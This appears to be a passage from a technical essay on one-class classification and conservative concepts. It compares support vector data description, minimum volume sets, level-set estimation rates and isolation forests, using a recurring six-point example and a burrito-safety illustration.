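The narrowest kernel gives almost the bare list of examples, and the widest gives the same single interval as the plain sphere. *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers* (Tax and Duin, 2001) describes the two limits in general. When the width *s* is small, nearly every example is a support vector and the score resembles a kernel (Parzen) density estimate. Setting ν = 1 has a similar effect at any width, because it forces all the weights to be equal. When *s* is very large, the kernel is close to $1-\|x-y\|^2/s^2$, and the dual reduces to finding the smallest ordinary sphere.

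In between, the region depends less on the width than a kernel density region does. Any width from about 0.26 to 1.9 gives exactly the two intervals in the second row. That range includes 1.41, which matches the bandwidth of 1.0 that produced an accepted region 6.3 long in the previous section. Most of the difference comes from the threshold, because the density region had to contain 95% of the estimated distribution, whereas the support vector region stops at the outermost examples.

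Stopping there keeps the regions tight but leaves no margin. None of the four accepts 4.8, or even 4.41. Tax and Duin estimate false rejection by the fraction of examples that are support vectors, since leaving out any other example doesn't change the region. For the widths in the table, this gives 6, 4, 2 and 2 out of 6, and leaving out each example in turn gives the same counts. The region for width 2 does as well as the single interval on false rejection, with about a third of the length.

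### What the error bound covers

Platt and colleagues also proved a guarantee for new instances, Theorem 7 of the 1999 report. It does not apply to the accepted region itself but to a slightly larger one, in which the threshold falls from ρ to ρ − γ for some γ above zero. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of the *n* training examples, the chance that a new positive instance lands outside this larger region is at most

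$$\frac{2}{n}\left(K+\log_2\frac{n^2}{2\delta}\right),$$

where

$$K=\frac{c_1}{\hat\gamma^2}\log_2(c_2\hat\gamma^2 n)+\frac{2D}{\hat\gamma}\log_2\!\left(e\left(\frac{(2n-1)\hat\gamma}{2D}+1\right)\right)+2.$$

Here $\hat\gamma$ is γ divided by $\|w\|$, and *D* is the total amount by which the training examples fall short of the original threshold. The theorem assumes that the training examples and the new instance are drawn independently from the same distribution, and that no single point has positive probability. Its main attraction is that it assumes nothing about the shape of that distribution.

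A bigger γ makes the bound smaller and the region larger. In the six-point example with *s* = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.38. Lowering it by 0.23 widens the two intervals to 0.6–1.8 and 3.6–4.8, tripling their total length from 0.8 to 2.4.

This guarantee limits false rejection, but not the volume of the region or what else the region accepts. It therefore cannot show that the boundary is tight, which a conservative concept also requires. Platt and colleagues said that they were not looking for the region of minimum volume, and they called their theory incomplete. Their algorithm minimises the length of *w*, which keeps the score function smooth, and any connection between that length and the region's volume depends on the kernel. The next section, on minimum volume sets, covers later work on whether the region converges to a density level set.

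The constant $c_1$ in the bound is also large, at 16 × 103², or about 170,000, and a data set of a few thousand examples cannot offset it. Weinstein comments that the bound is too loose to apply directly in practice. It is better read as explaining why the method generalises at all.

### Setting the width without negative examples

Since the theorem does not help to choose a width, the user needs some penalty for size. In their 2001 paper, Tax and Duin manufacture one. They scatter artificial outliers uniformly through the smallest sphere around the examples, so that the fraction the classifier accepts estimates its share of the sphere's volume. Then they choose *s* and ν to minimise

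$$\lambda\,\frac{\text{number of support vectors}}{n}+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{\text{artificial outliers accepted}}{\text{artificial outliers}}.$$

On the six points with λ = 1/2, the artificial outliers fall evenly between 1.0 and 4.4. The four widths in the table above score 0.50, 0.45, 0.34 and 0.67, so the criterion picks a width of 2 and rejects the gap without needing a negative example.

The method also gave a sensible result on handwritten threes. Tax and Duin reduced each image to about 30 features and trained on 400 threes, using 100,000 artificial outliers. The classifier used 11% of the training examples as support vectors and rejected 12% of 200 new threes. One of the rejected images was a "13" that had not been split into separate digits.

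A harder test used images containing two textures. The researchers trained the classifier on 400 small patches of one texture and checked how many patches of the other it accepted. The table gives the results for the first image, averaged over five runs. For the last row, they drew the artificial outliers from a box instead of a sphere.

| Features | Target patches rejected | Artificial outliers accepted | Other texture accepted |
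|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 4.9% | 0.0% | 41.9% |
| 35 | 3.0% | 1.4% | 40.0% |
| 12 | 6.5% | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| 12 (box) | 1.6% | 0.0% | 50.7% |

With 160 features, almost none of the 100,000 artificial outliers landed inside the region, however loose it was. The volume penalty was therefore close to zero for every setting, and the method produced something near a plain sphere. One of the settings that Tax and Duin chose by hand gave a tighter region, which rejected 17% of the target patches and accepted only 3.5% of the other texture. The box failed at just 12 features because most of its volume is in the corners, far from the data. The general problem is that small differences in length become large differences in volume in high dimensions. A cube with edges 10% longer than another's has 2.6 times the volume in 10 dimensions and about 14,000 times in 100.

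The result on the third image was worse, and extra outliers would not have fixed it. The classifier's region was small by volume, accepting about 10% of the artificial outliers, but it also accepted 99% of the other texture, which it was supposed to reject. The target texture consisted of straws and the other of shorter pieces of the same straws, which formed a tight cluster inside the target class.

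### Adding a few negatives

SVDD can use real negatives when they exist. Each one adds a constraint requiring it to lie outside the sphere, with its own slack and penalty. In the dual, its weight has a minus sign, so it pushes the centre away.

How much a negative example tightens the region also depends on the kernel. In the six-point example with a Gaussian kernel of width 3, the region is the whole interval from 1.0 to 4.4. If we add a negative example at 2.7 and allow no slack, the new solution puts 2.7 exactly on the boundary but keeps 2.6 and 2.8 inside, so the negative removes only a single point. This is a small case of the botulinum problem from the first section. With a width of 2 or less, the classifier would have rejected the whole middle of the gap before seeing any negative.

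### Newer shapes

*A Mathematical Optimization Approach to Multisphere Support Vector Data Description* (Blanco, Espejo and colleagues, 2025) changes the shape of the region directly by fitting several spheres at once. The method assigns each example to one sphere and minimises the sum of the squared radii plus the usual penalty for examples left outside. Earlier methods of this kind alternated between clustering the examples and fitting the spheres, and could get stuck on a poor solution. Blanco and colleagues solve the joint problem exactly and report clear gains in accuracy and robustness over existing heuristics.

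With two spheres and *C* = 1, the six-point example gives the intervals 1.0 to 1.4 and 4.0 to 4.4 without a kernel. The sum of squared radii is 0.08, compared with 2.89 for the single sphere. But someone has to choose the number of spheres. With five, four of them shrink to single points, and the description is almost a list of the six points.

*Decomposing one-class support vector machine into an ensemble of one-data support vector* (2026) goes further and trains a separate machine on every example. With a Gaussian kernel, each machine accepts a ball around its example. A combined classifier that takes the highest score from any machine accepts a union of balls, and one that adds the scores thresholds a kernel density estimate. These are the two methods of the previous section, and neither is reliably better than the original machine. On one set of optical digits, the original scored 21.6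 and a version using the maximum scored 90.9, but on the Ecoli data set the original scored 77 and the same version 41.7.

Instead of choosing a kernel, researchers can train a neural network to do the mapping. Deep SVDD, as described in *Neural quantum support vector data description for one-class classification* (Im, Oh and Park, 2026), trains the network to bring the mapped examples as close as possible to a fixed centre. The network could achieve this by mapping every input to the centre, but then the sphere would have zero radius and the classifier would accept everything. To prevent this, designers fix the centre away from zero, remove the constant terms from the network and use activation functions without an upper limit. Im and colleagues add a quantum circuit after the network. In most of their tests, which included images of digits and clothing, their version separated the target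 class from the others better than ordinary Deep SVDD did, with fewer parameters to train.

Even without a total collapse, a small sphere in a learned space may not be small in the original measurements, because the network can discard any feature that does not vary among the positive examples. For burritos, this could include the botulinum measurement.

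## The smallest region that holds most of the probability

Support vector methods control the volume of the accepted region only indirectly. We could instead minimise the volume itself. Let *P* be the distribution of true instances, as before, and let μ be the reference measure, the rule for measuring the size of a region, which is usually ordinary volume. Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, study the region

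$$G^*_\alpha = \arg\min_G\,\{\mu(G) : P(G)\ge\alpha\}.$$

With α = 0.95, this *minimum volume set* is the smallest region that holds 95% of the probability. It does well on all three tests from the first section because it covers most instances, including new ones, and no region with the same coverage is smaller. Finding this set is difficult because *P* is unknown.

Suppose we know how the instances are distributed. Half are spread evenly between 1.0 and 1.4, where the density is 1.25, and half are spread evenly between 4.0 and 6.0, where the density is 0.25. The smallest region holding 50% of the probability is the dense cluster, with a length of 0.4. To hold 80%, we keep that cluster and add any parts of the looser one with a total length of 1.2.

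A minimum volume set always fills up in this order, densest points first. If a region left out some points that were denser than others it included, we could swap equal volumes of the two, gain probability, and then trim the region. This is the reason for a lemma that Scott and Nowak take from earlier work. If *P* has a density *f* with respect to μ, then for each α there is a level $\lambda_\alpha$ such that every minimum volume set satisfies

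$$\{x : f(x) > \lambda_\alpha\} \subset G^*_\alpha \subset \{x : f(x)\ge\lambda_\alpha\}.$$

In the example with α = 0.8, the level is 0.25, and the region must contain all of the dense cluster and may contain any suitable part of the loose one. Every density level set is a minimum volume set, but this example shows that the converse can fail where the density is flat. If the points with a density of exactly $\lambda_\alpha$ have no volume, the three sets are the same.

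### Fixing the mass or fixing the density

The user can therefore choose either the mass α or the density level. Scott and Nowak prefer the mass, partly because it is easier to interpret. The level also depends on the units. If the measurements above are in centimetres, a level of 0.2 accepts both clusters. In millimetres every density is a tenth as large, so the same level accepts nothing, but the smallest region holding 95% of the probability is unchanged.

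But a density level has a meaning too, as a price for volume. The *excess mass* of a region is

$$P(G)-\lambda\,\mu(G),$$

and adding a point to the region raises it only if the density there is above λ. So the level set at λ is the region with the greatest excess mass. This is close to the quantity that Arbital's reader proposed to minimise, which gave false acceptance a hundred times the weight of false rejection. Without its complexity term, that rule accepts a point only if true instances are at least a hundred times as dense there as everything else.

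I think this gives someone who wants a conservative concept a reason to fix the level.

When the target probability mass is fixed, the region grows until it reaches that target, even if the last few instances are thinly spread. In the example above, raising the target from 50% to 80% quadruples the region's length, from 0.4 to 1.6.

### Why the class of regions must be limited

Since *P* is unknown, we have to replace *P*(*G*) with $\hat P(G)$, the share of the training examples that fall in *G*. We can then pick the smallest region that contains a large enough share, but we have to limit which regions are candidates. Otherwise, in the six-point example, the rule picks only the six points themselves.

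So we have to choose a class $\mathcal G$ of candidate regions before looking at the data. The table shows the smallest region containing all six examples when the candidates are unions of at most *k* intervals.

| Intervals allowed | Smallest total length | What the region looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 1.0 to 4.4, including the gap |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 to 1.4 and 4.0 to 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | as above, with one example split off as a single point |
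| 6 | 0 | the six single points |

The second interval removes the gap, and each later one only isolates an example. Minimising the volume gives no reason to stop at two, because a larger class of regions always contains one at least as small.

Scott and Nowak's simplest class consists of unions of equal cells. To find the smallest region in it, they add cells in order of how many examples each contains, starting with the fullest, until the region holds the required share. The cell width plays the role of the bandwidth. With cells of width 0.5 starting at 0, the six examples fall in two cells, and the region is 1.0 to 1.5 and 4.0 to 4.5. With width 1, the region is 1 to 2 and 4 to 5, which accepts 4.8. With width 2.5, the region is 0 to 5, which also accepts the gap.

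### What a finite sample guarantees

A limited class helps because the share of examples in a region is then close to its true probability for all the candidates at once. Let φ be a tolerance such that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, $|P(G)-\hat P(G)|\le\varphi$ for every *G* in the class. Scott and Nowak's estimator is

$$\hat G = \arg\min_{G\in\mathcal G}\,\{\mu(G) : \hat P(G)\ge\alpha-\varphi\}.$$

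Their Theorem 3 guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, two things hold together:

$$P(\hat G)\ge\alpha-2\varphi \quad\text{and}\quad \mu(\hat G)\le\mu_{\mathcal G,\alpha},$$

where $\mu_{\mathcal G,\alpha}$ is the smallest volume of any region in the class whose true probability is at least α.

To prove this, suppose every region's share is within φ of its true probability. The best region in the class has a true probability of at least α, so its share is at least α − φ and it is among the candidates. The estimator picks the smallest candidate, so its choice is no larger than the best region. The chosen region also has a share of at least α − φ, so its true probability is at least α − 2φ.

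The size of φ depends on how flexible the class is. A common measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension V*, the largest number of points from which the class can pick out every possible subset. For single intervals *V* is 2, because no interval can contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. For unions of two intervals it is 4. Scott and Nowak give the tolerance

$$\varphi=\sqrt{\frac{32\,(V\log n+\log(8/\delta))}{n}}$$

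for a class with VC dimension *V*, and

$$\varphi=\sqrt{\frac{\log N+\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for a class of *N* regions. The table puts numbers into both, with α = 0.95 and δ = 0.05. The second class consists of all unions of 20 fixed cells, which makes about a million regions.

| Examples | φ, two intervals | Guaranteed probability | φ, 20 cells | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.02 | none | 0.094 | 0.76 |
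| 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.030 | 0.89 |
| 100,000 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.009 | 0.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.003 | 0.94 |

With 1,000 examples and two intervals, the tolerance exceeds α, so even the empty region qualifies and the estimator returns it. Guaranteeing a probability of 0.90 would take about 3.3 million examples. The bound for fixed cells is far more useful, but it compares the estimate only with other unions of those cells, which may not approximate the true region well.

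Scott and Nowak separate these two sources of error. The *excess volume*, $\mu(\hat G)-\mu(G^*_\alpha)$, is at most the difference in volume between the best region in the class and the best region of any kind. The *missing mass*, $\alpha-P(\hat G)$, is at most 2φ. A richer class lowers the first limit and raises the second. If the concept has two clusters and the class contains only single intervals, more examples will never eliminate the excess volume. To remove both errors, the class has to grow with the sample. For cells, it is enough that they shrink while their number grows more slowly than the number of examples. Both errors then go to zero whatever the distribution, though this result gives no rate of convergence.

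The guarantee suits a conservative concept because sampling error never makes the region larger than the best one in the class, and causes only false rejection. Scott and Nowak treat this as a drawback, because the estimate tends to be too small, and they let the user multiply the tolerance in the constraint by a factor between −1 and 1. A factor of −1 guarantees that the region really holds a share α of the probability, but makes it larger. A factor of 0 gives the estimator that Polonik studied in 1997. In simulations with two features and between 100 and 1,000,000 examples, a factor of 0 gave a lower total error than a factor of 1. But that total weights missing mass and excess volume equally, so someone who minds false acceptance more would have reason to keep the factor at 1.

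They also tried regions built from decision trees, where the theoretical penalty was so large that they had to multiply it by 0.01 to get meaningful results. This scaling preserves the convergence rates but makes the constants larger. A second penalty needed no scaling but allowed tiny isolated cells that held a single example, which partly returns to just listing the examples. Of the penalties they tried, a modified version that also penalized volume worked best.

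### How fast the region converges

Stronger assumptions about *P* give a rate at which the error shrinks. The rate depends on how we measure the distance between the estimated region and the true one, and the literature uses several distances:

- The *symmetric difference* is the set of points that lie in one region but not the other, and its volume is the most common measure of error.
- The *excess-mass deficit* weights those points as Qiao did, by how far their density is from the level, so mistakes near the boundary count for little.
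- The *Hausdorff distance* is the furthest that any point of either region lies from the other region.

Suppose the true region is 1.0 to 1.4 and 4.0 to 4.4, and the estimate adds a stray interval of length 0.001 at 9. The symmetric difference has a volume of 0.001, but the Hausdorff distance is 4.6. If the estimate instead consists of single points spaced 0.01 apart throughout the true region, the Hausdorff distance is 0.005, although the estimate covers none of the region's volume. Rodríguez-Casal and Saavedra-Nieves (2014), in *A fully data-driven method for estimating density level sets*, describe the Hausdorff distance as measuring physical proximity and the symmetric difference as measuring similarity in content, and note that neither fully captures shape. Guaranteeing a small Hausdorff distance rules out accepting points far from the true region, which matters for a conservative concept,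 but the estimate could still be a list of isolated points.

All the rates below assume that the examples are drawn independently from *P*. Polonik's 1997 paper, which Scott and Nowak call pioneering, also assumes that the density is smooth and that the minimum volume changes continuously with α. Its rates depend on how rich the class of candidate regions is, and they hold only in the limit of large samples.

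Other results depend on how steeply the density crosses the level. Polonik introduced the relevant condition in 1995, and Tsybakov used it in 1997 to analyse a localised search for the region with the greatest excess mass, measuring the error by the symmetric difference. Rigollet and Vert (2009), in *Optimal rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets*, call it the *γ-exponent*. A density has γ-exponent at level λ if, for some constant *c* and all small ε,

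$$\mu\{x : 0<|f(x)-\lambda|<\varepsilon\}\le c\,\varepsilon^\gamma.$$

The left side is the volume of the points that an error of ε in the density could put on the wrong side of the level. If the density on a line falls steadily through the level, these points cover a length proportional to ε, so γ is 1. If the density flattens as it crosses the level, like the curve $-x^3$ at zero, the length shrinks only as $\varepsilon^{1/3}$, so γ is 1/3.

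Rigollet and Vert also assume that the density is bounded and has smoothness β near the level. For β up to 1, this means the density changes by at most a constant times $s^\beta$ over a short distance *s*. Higher values of β also restrict its derivatives. The density can be much rougher away from the level. Their estimator is a thresholded kernel density estimate. Its rates, given in the table below, require $\gamma \min(\beta, 1) \le 1$.

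Scott and Nowak instead make an assumption about the boundary of the true region. They divide a unit cube into $m^d$ equal cells, where *d* is the number of features, and assume that the boundary crosses at most a constant times $m^{d-1}$ of them. For example, on a 100 by 100 grid, a smooth curve might cross a few hundred of the 10,000 cells, while a sufficiently crinkled one would cross far more. They also assume a bounded density and at least two features.

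Two later results make stronger assumptions. *Minimax Hausdorff estimation of density level sets* (Rodríguez-Casal and Saavedra-Nieves, 2019) assumes that near the level the density has *p* continuous derivatives and a slope that never falls to zero or changes abruptly. *Cube root weak convergence of empirical estimators of a density level set* (Berthet and Einmahl, 2020) assumes that the true region is convex and belongs to a known, suitably limited class of convex sets, such as ellipsoids. It also assumes that the density crosses the level with a definite slope.

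| Result | Distance | Error after *n* examples, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Scott and Nowak | excess volume plus missing mass | $(\log n/n)^{1/d}$ |
| Rigollet and Vert | excess-mass deficit | $n^{-(1+\gamma)\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ |
| Rigollet and Vert | volume of the symmetric difference | $(\log n/n)^{\gamma\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ |
| Rodríguez-Casal and Saavedra-Nieves | Hausdorff distance, and volume of the symmetric difference | the larger of $(\log n/n)^{p/(d+2p)}$ and $(\log n/n)^{2/(d+1)}$ |
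| Berthet and Einmahl | volume of the symmetric difference | $n^{-1/3}$ |

With one feature and β = γ = 1, Rigollet and Vert's rate for the symmetric difference is $n^{-1/3}$, ignoring the logarithmic factor, so halving the error takes about 8 times as many examples. If the density crosses the level more gently, so that γ is 1/2, halving the error takes about 64 times as many. They prove that when γβ is at most 1, no estimator can improve on these rates for all the densities that meet the assumptions. Most of the rates get worse as *d* grows, which a later section discusses.

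These results weaken the support vector methods' original case for avoiding density estimation. Rigollet and Vert attribute the low opinion of thresholded density estimates to comparisons made under different assumptions for the two kinds of method. Under suitable assumptions about the density near the level, no method can do better than a thresholded estimate. The user still has to choose the bandwidth, and the best choice depends on β.

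Rigollet and Vert raise their estimator's density threshold by a small offset that shrinks as *n* grows, which makes the estimator more conservative. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the density is exactly 0.5 everywhere between 0 and 1, and lower elsewhere. No point has a density above 0.5, but without the offset, an estimate that is slightly too high would accept the whole interval. The offset matters for the symmetric difference but not for the excess-mass deficit, which gives no weight to points whose density exactly equals the original threshold.

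Rodríguez-Casal and Saavedra-Nieves use the density estimate only to sort the examples. Those with an estimated density clearly above the level count as inside, those clearly below it count as outside, and the rest are ignored. The region is the *r-convex hull* of the inside examples, which is what remains after removing every open ball of radius *r* that contains none of them. In the six-point example, if all six count as inside, any *r* above 0.1 and up to 1.3 gives the two intervals 1.0 to 1.4 and 4.0 to 4.4. With a larger *r*, the ball does not fit into the gap between the intervals, so the hull includes the gap.

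To choose *r*, they find the largest value for which the hull contains no outside example, then reduce it slightly. In their 2014 paper, they prove that, with enough data, the resulting region lies entirely within the true level set, as a conservative concept requires. But the method uses outside examples to locate gaps, and the six-point example has none. Nothing therefore limits *r*, and the hull is the single interval from 1.0 to 4.4.

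Berthet and Einmahl's rate is the only one in the table that does not depend on the number of features, and it relies on the shape assumption. They imagine three statisticians. The first knows the density level of the true region. The second knows its probability and looks for the smallest region that contains that share of the examples. The third knows its volume and looks for the region of that volume that contains the most examples. In large samples the second and third statisticians' answers are indistinguishable, while the first's can differ. All three would accept the gap in the six-point example, because a convex set on a line is a single interval.

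### Turning the problem into classification

None of these distances can be computed in practice, because the true region is unknown. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, strongly believe that no method can estimate the volume of the symmetric difference from positive examples with guaranteed accuracy. They offer a substitute that can be measured, but it requires μ to be a probability distribution, such as the uniform distribution on a box.

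The idea is to treat the positive examples as one class and random draws from μ as the other, and to train an ordinary two-class classifier. Give the positive class a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the artificial class a weight of λ/(1 + λ). The weighted error of a classifier that accepts the region *G* is

$$R(G)=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,(1-P(G))+\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,\mu(G).$$

At a point *x* where *P* has density *f*(*x*) relative to μ, the two classes have weights proportional to *f*(*x*) and λ. The best classifier accepts the point if *f*(*x*) is larger than λ, so its region is the level set at λ. Rearranging the formula gives an excess mass of 1 − (1 + λ)*R*(*G*), so minimising the error *R*(*G*) is the same as maximising the excess mass. Steinwart and colleagues also prove that the error approaches its minimum exactly when the symmetric difference shrinks to zero, provided that the points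 where *f*(*x*) = λ have no volume.

Both terms are easy to estimate, the first from fresh positive examples and the second from fresh draws from μ. In the six-point example, let μ be uniform from 0 to 10, let λ be 1, and use the left-out examples to estimate false rejection. The score penalises both regions that are too loose and regions that are too tight, so accepting everything from 0 to 10 scores 0.5, and so does accepting only the six points. The single interval scores 0.34, and the two intervals that end at the outermost examples score 0.37. Widening those two intervals by 0.2 at each end lowers the score to 0.08.

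Tax and Duin used an earlier version of this idea when they generated artificial outliers to choose a kernel width. Steinwart and colleagues give the conditions that make it sound. The artificial points must come from the μ that defines the density, and the weights must match the chosen level. They warn that other sampling plans may perform badly. They also prove that a two-class support vector machine trained this way converges to the best possible error if the kernel is flexible enough and the penalty on complexity shrinks at a suitable rate.

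In experiments by Steinwart and colleagues, the two-class machine did better than the one-class machine. On simulated data with ten features, drawn from a nearly normal distribution or a mixture of two, the one-class machine was clearly worse than three competitors when λ was small. On 16 months of network traffic from one computer, summarised in 12 features per hour, the two-class machine and a mixture of normal distributions both did much better than the one-class machine at nearly every level. Steinwart and colleagues admit that the comparison may be unfair because the one-class machine does not use μ. They also tried kernel density estimates but left them out of the results because the estimates were substantially worse every time.

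### What the one-class support vector machine converges to

Schölkopf and colleagues had shown that the one-class support vector machine excludes about the intended fraction of examples. Whether its region also tends towards the smallest one was an open question until Vert and Vert (2006), in *Consistency and Convergence Rates of One-Class SVMs and Related Algorithms*, found what its score function converges to. They write the method as minimising

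$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max(0,\,1-g(x_i))+c\,\|g\|^2,$$

where *g* is the score function and the constant *c*, which plays the part of ν, sets the penalty on its complexity. They use a Gaussian kernel scaled so that it integrates to 1. As the number of examples grows, *c* stays fixed and the kernel width shrinks to zero at a suitable rate. The score then converges to

$$g(x)=\begin{cases} f(x)/2c & \text{if } f(x)\le 2c,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

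The method was designed to avoid estimating the density, but its score estimates the density anyway, capped at 2*c*. For example, suppose the density is 1.25 between 1.0 and 1.4, 0.25 between 4.0 and 6.0, and 0 elsewhere, and let 2*c* be 1. The score then approaches 1 on the first cluster, 0.25 on the second and 0 elsewhere, so a cutoff of 0.2 accepts both clusters and a cutoff of 0.5 accepts only the denser one.

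Vert and Vert conclude that thresholding the score gives a consistent estimate of any level set below 2*c*, with the error measured by the excess-mass deficit. They assume that the density is bounded and that all instances fall within a bounded region. The result does not cover the level 2*c*, which corresponds to the usual cutoff, a score of 1. The limiting score is flat at 1 wherever the density is above 2*c*, so even a tiny error can put a point from the densest part of the concept below the cutoff. A user who wants this guarantee has to set the cutoff below 1 and shrink the kernel width as data accumulate. The convergence rate they derive for the score's regularised error is always slower than $1/\sqrt n$.

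### Measuring the volume directly

Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott, in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines*, compared the one-class and two-class machines by the volume of their regions. They trained on only one class from each of five standard classification data sets and aimed for a region holding 90% of that class. For the two-class machine, they fixed the false rejection rate at 10% and minimised the share of artificial points accepted. The one-class machine used artificial points only to choose its settings. The table gives averages over 30 random splits, with artificial points drawn independently from a box around the data. The one-class figure comes first in each cell.

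| Data set | Features | Target class accepted | Share of the box accepted | Other real class accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 2 | 81.1%, 89.5% | 38.4%, 36.7% | 32.6%, 19.8% |
| Thyroid | 5 | 87.7%, 88.0% | 37.1%, 31.9% | 14.5%, 24.0% |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 88.4%, 89.7% | 29.7%, 12.1% | 80.0%, 62.5% |
| Heart | 13 | 88.3%, 88.3% | 28.3%, 13.6% | 61.3%, 41.1% |
| Ringnorm | 20 | 90.4%, 89.2% | 2.2%, 2.0% | 0.5%, 0.5% |

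The two-class regions were smaller on all five data sets, and less than half the size on breast cancer and heart. They were also more dependable. Davenport and colleagues scored each region by its volume plus ten times any shortfall below 90%. On the banana data, the one-class machine had a median score of 0.50 but a mean of 1.36, because it did very badly on some splits. The two-class machine had a median of 0.42 and a mean of 0.53. Davenport and colleagues suspect that part of its advantage comes from more accurate estimates of its error rates.

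With 20 features, few independently drawn points land near the data, so Davenport and colleagues also tried drawing points from balls around the examples. They write that the two-class machine trained this way always beat the one-class machine on the volume score. On ringnorm, however, their figures show it doing slightly worse, with a mean of 0.058 against 0.053 for the best one-class versions, though the difference is well within the noise.

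The last column of the table shows how misleading volume can be. On the thyroid data, the two-class region was smaller but accepted more of the other class. With artificial points drawn near the examples, the two-class region for the heart data shrank to 0.2% of the box but accepted 61% of the other class, while a classifier trained on both real classes accepted 23%. Davenport and colleagues suspect that the discrete features in the heart data distort the volume. On three of the five data sets, access to the other class made little difference, and they take this as a sign that it is often reasonable to assume non-instances are spread uniformly. That assumption was poor for the heart data, which was apparent only from the examples of the other class.

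## Isolation forests and the shape of the region they accept

The methods so far all describe the positive examples and reject whatever falls outside the description. In *Isolation Forest*, Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008) proposed looking for anomalies directly instead, relying on the fact that anomalies are few and differ from the normal points. If we keep splitting a data set in two at random places, an anomaly will usually be alone after a few splits, while a point in a dense region will need many. We can therefore use the number of splits as a score, without computing any distance or density.

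The method is fast and does well in comparisons of anomaly detectors, which a later section examines. But the region it accepts has an odd shape, which matters a great deal for a conservative concept.

### Counting cuts

An *isolation tree* records one series of random cuts:

1. Draw a random subsample of ψ examples, by default 256.
2. Pick a feature at random, then a cut point at random between the smallest and largest values of that feature in the subsample. Divide the subsample there.
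3. Do the same within each part, using the smallest and largest values in that part. Stop when a part holds a single example or the tree reaches its height limit, which is $\log_2\psi$ rounded up, or 8 cuts for 256 examples.

A forest usually has about 100 such trees. To score a point *x*, we follow the cuts down each tree and count them. This count is the *path length* *h*(*x*). If the tree hit its height limit while *m* examples were still together, we add *c*(*m*), an estimate of how many more cuts it would have taken to separate them:

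$$c(m)=2\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{m-1}\right)-\frac{2(m-1)}{m}.$$

The same quantity puts the final score on a fixed scale:

$$s(x)=2^{-E[h(x)]/c(\psi)},$$

where $E[h(x)]$ is the average path length over the trees. For 256 examples, *c* is about 10.2. A point with an average path of 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one with an average of 4 scores 0.76. *Isolation Forest*'s original advice, which *Deep Anomaly Detection in Text* (2024) passes on, is to treat a score close to 1 as an anomaly. To get a one-class classifier, we choose a threshold and accept every point that scores below it.

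Each tree uses at most 256 examples, so the time to build the trees does not grow with the data set. Scoring a point takes at most 800 comparisons (100 trees with 8 cuts each), so the time to score a whole data set is proportional to its size. Subsampling also thins out tight groups of anomalies, whose members would otherwise make one another hard to isolate.

The drawback is that the results depend partly on chance. *Real-bogus scores for active anomaly detection* (2024) reports a search for unusual astronomical objects, run with the standard settings and three different random seeds. Of the 100 objects with the highest anomaly scores, 11 were artefacts in one run, 48 in another and 22 in the third.

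### Beyond the last example

Every cut falls between the smallest and largest training values of some feature. Consider the smallest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains all the training examples. Moving each out-of-range feature of a point outside the box to the nearest value in range projects the point onto the box's surface. The point and its projection are on the same side of every cut in every tree, so they get exactly the same score. This remains true with subsampling and height limits, because the range of each subsample lies inside the range of the full data.

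Wherever the accepted region touches the surface of the box, it extends outwards without limit. The region is closed, in the sense that Tax wanted, only if the threshold rejects every point on that surface, including every training example with the smallest or largest value of any feature.

Suppose a burrito is ordinary in every respect except that its botulinum level is higher than any in the training burritos. However large the dose, an isolation forest gives it the same score as if its level equaled the highest in training. In the version of the algorithm that Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, a tree cuts only on features that take more than one value among the remaining examples. If every training burrito had the same botulinum reading, such as zero, the forest therefore ignores botulinum altogether, and a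 poisoned burrito gets the same score as an otherwise identical safe one. Balls of a fixed radius would reject a burrito with a large enough dose.

### Between the examples

Zheng and colleagues also derived the exact expected path length for data with one feature, assuming that each tree uses all the examples and grows until it has isolated every one. A fully grown tree has one fewer cut than it has examples, as *Functional Isolation Forest* (2019) notes. So when the examples are sorted on a line, $x_1<x_2<\dots<x_n$, each gap between neighbours gets exactly one cut, however wide it is.

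Consider the gap between $x_{j-1}$ and $x_j$, somewhere to the left of $x_i$. Its cut lies on the path to $x_i$ only if it is the first cut to fall anywhere between $x_{j-1}$ and $x_i$. If another came first, it would have already separated $x_i$ from the gap. Cuts fall uniformly, so the probability of being first is the gap's share of that distance. Let $w_j$ be the width of the gap that ends at $x_j$, so that $w_2$ is the first gap. Adding up the probabilities for the gaps on both sides gives

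$$E[h(x_i)]=\sum_{j=2}^{i}\frac{w_j}{w_j+\dots+w_i}+\sum_{j=i+1}^{n}\frac{w_j}{w_{i+1}+\dots+w_j}.$$

In the six-point example, the expected path to 1.0 is 1 + 0.5 + 0.87 + 0.06 + 0.06, or 2.49 cuts.

Now take a new point *x* between two neighbours, $x_i$ and $x_{i+1}$. The single cut in that gap is equally likely to fall anywhere in it. If it falls above *x*, then *x* follows $x_i$ all the way down the tree, and otherwise it follows $x_{i+1}$. The exact position of the cut has no effect on later cuts, which depend only on the examples in each part. The expected path length is therefore a weighted average of the two neighbours' values, and it changes along a straight line from one to the other:

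$$E[h(x)]=E[h(x_i)]+\frac{x-x_i}{x_{i+1}-x_i}\bigl(E[h(x_{i+1})]-E[h(x_i)]\bigr).$$

The table gives the results for the lower three examples and the three test points. The upper three examples mirror the lower ones.

| Point | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected path length | 2.49 | 3.06 | 2.64 | 2.64 | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| Score | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

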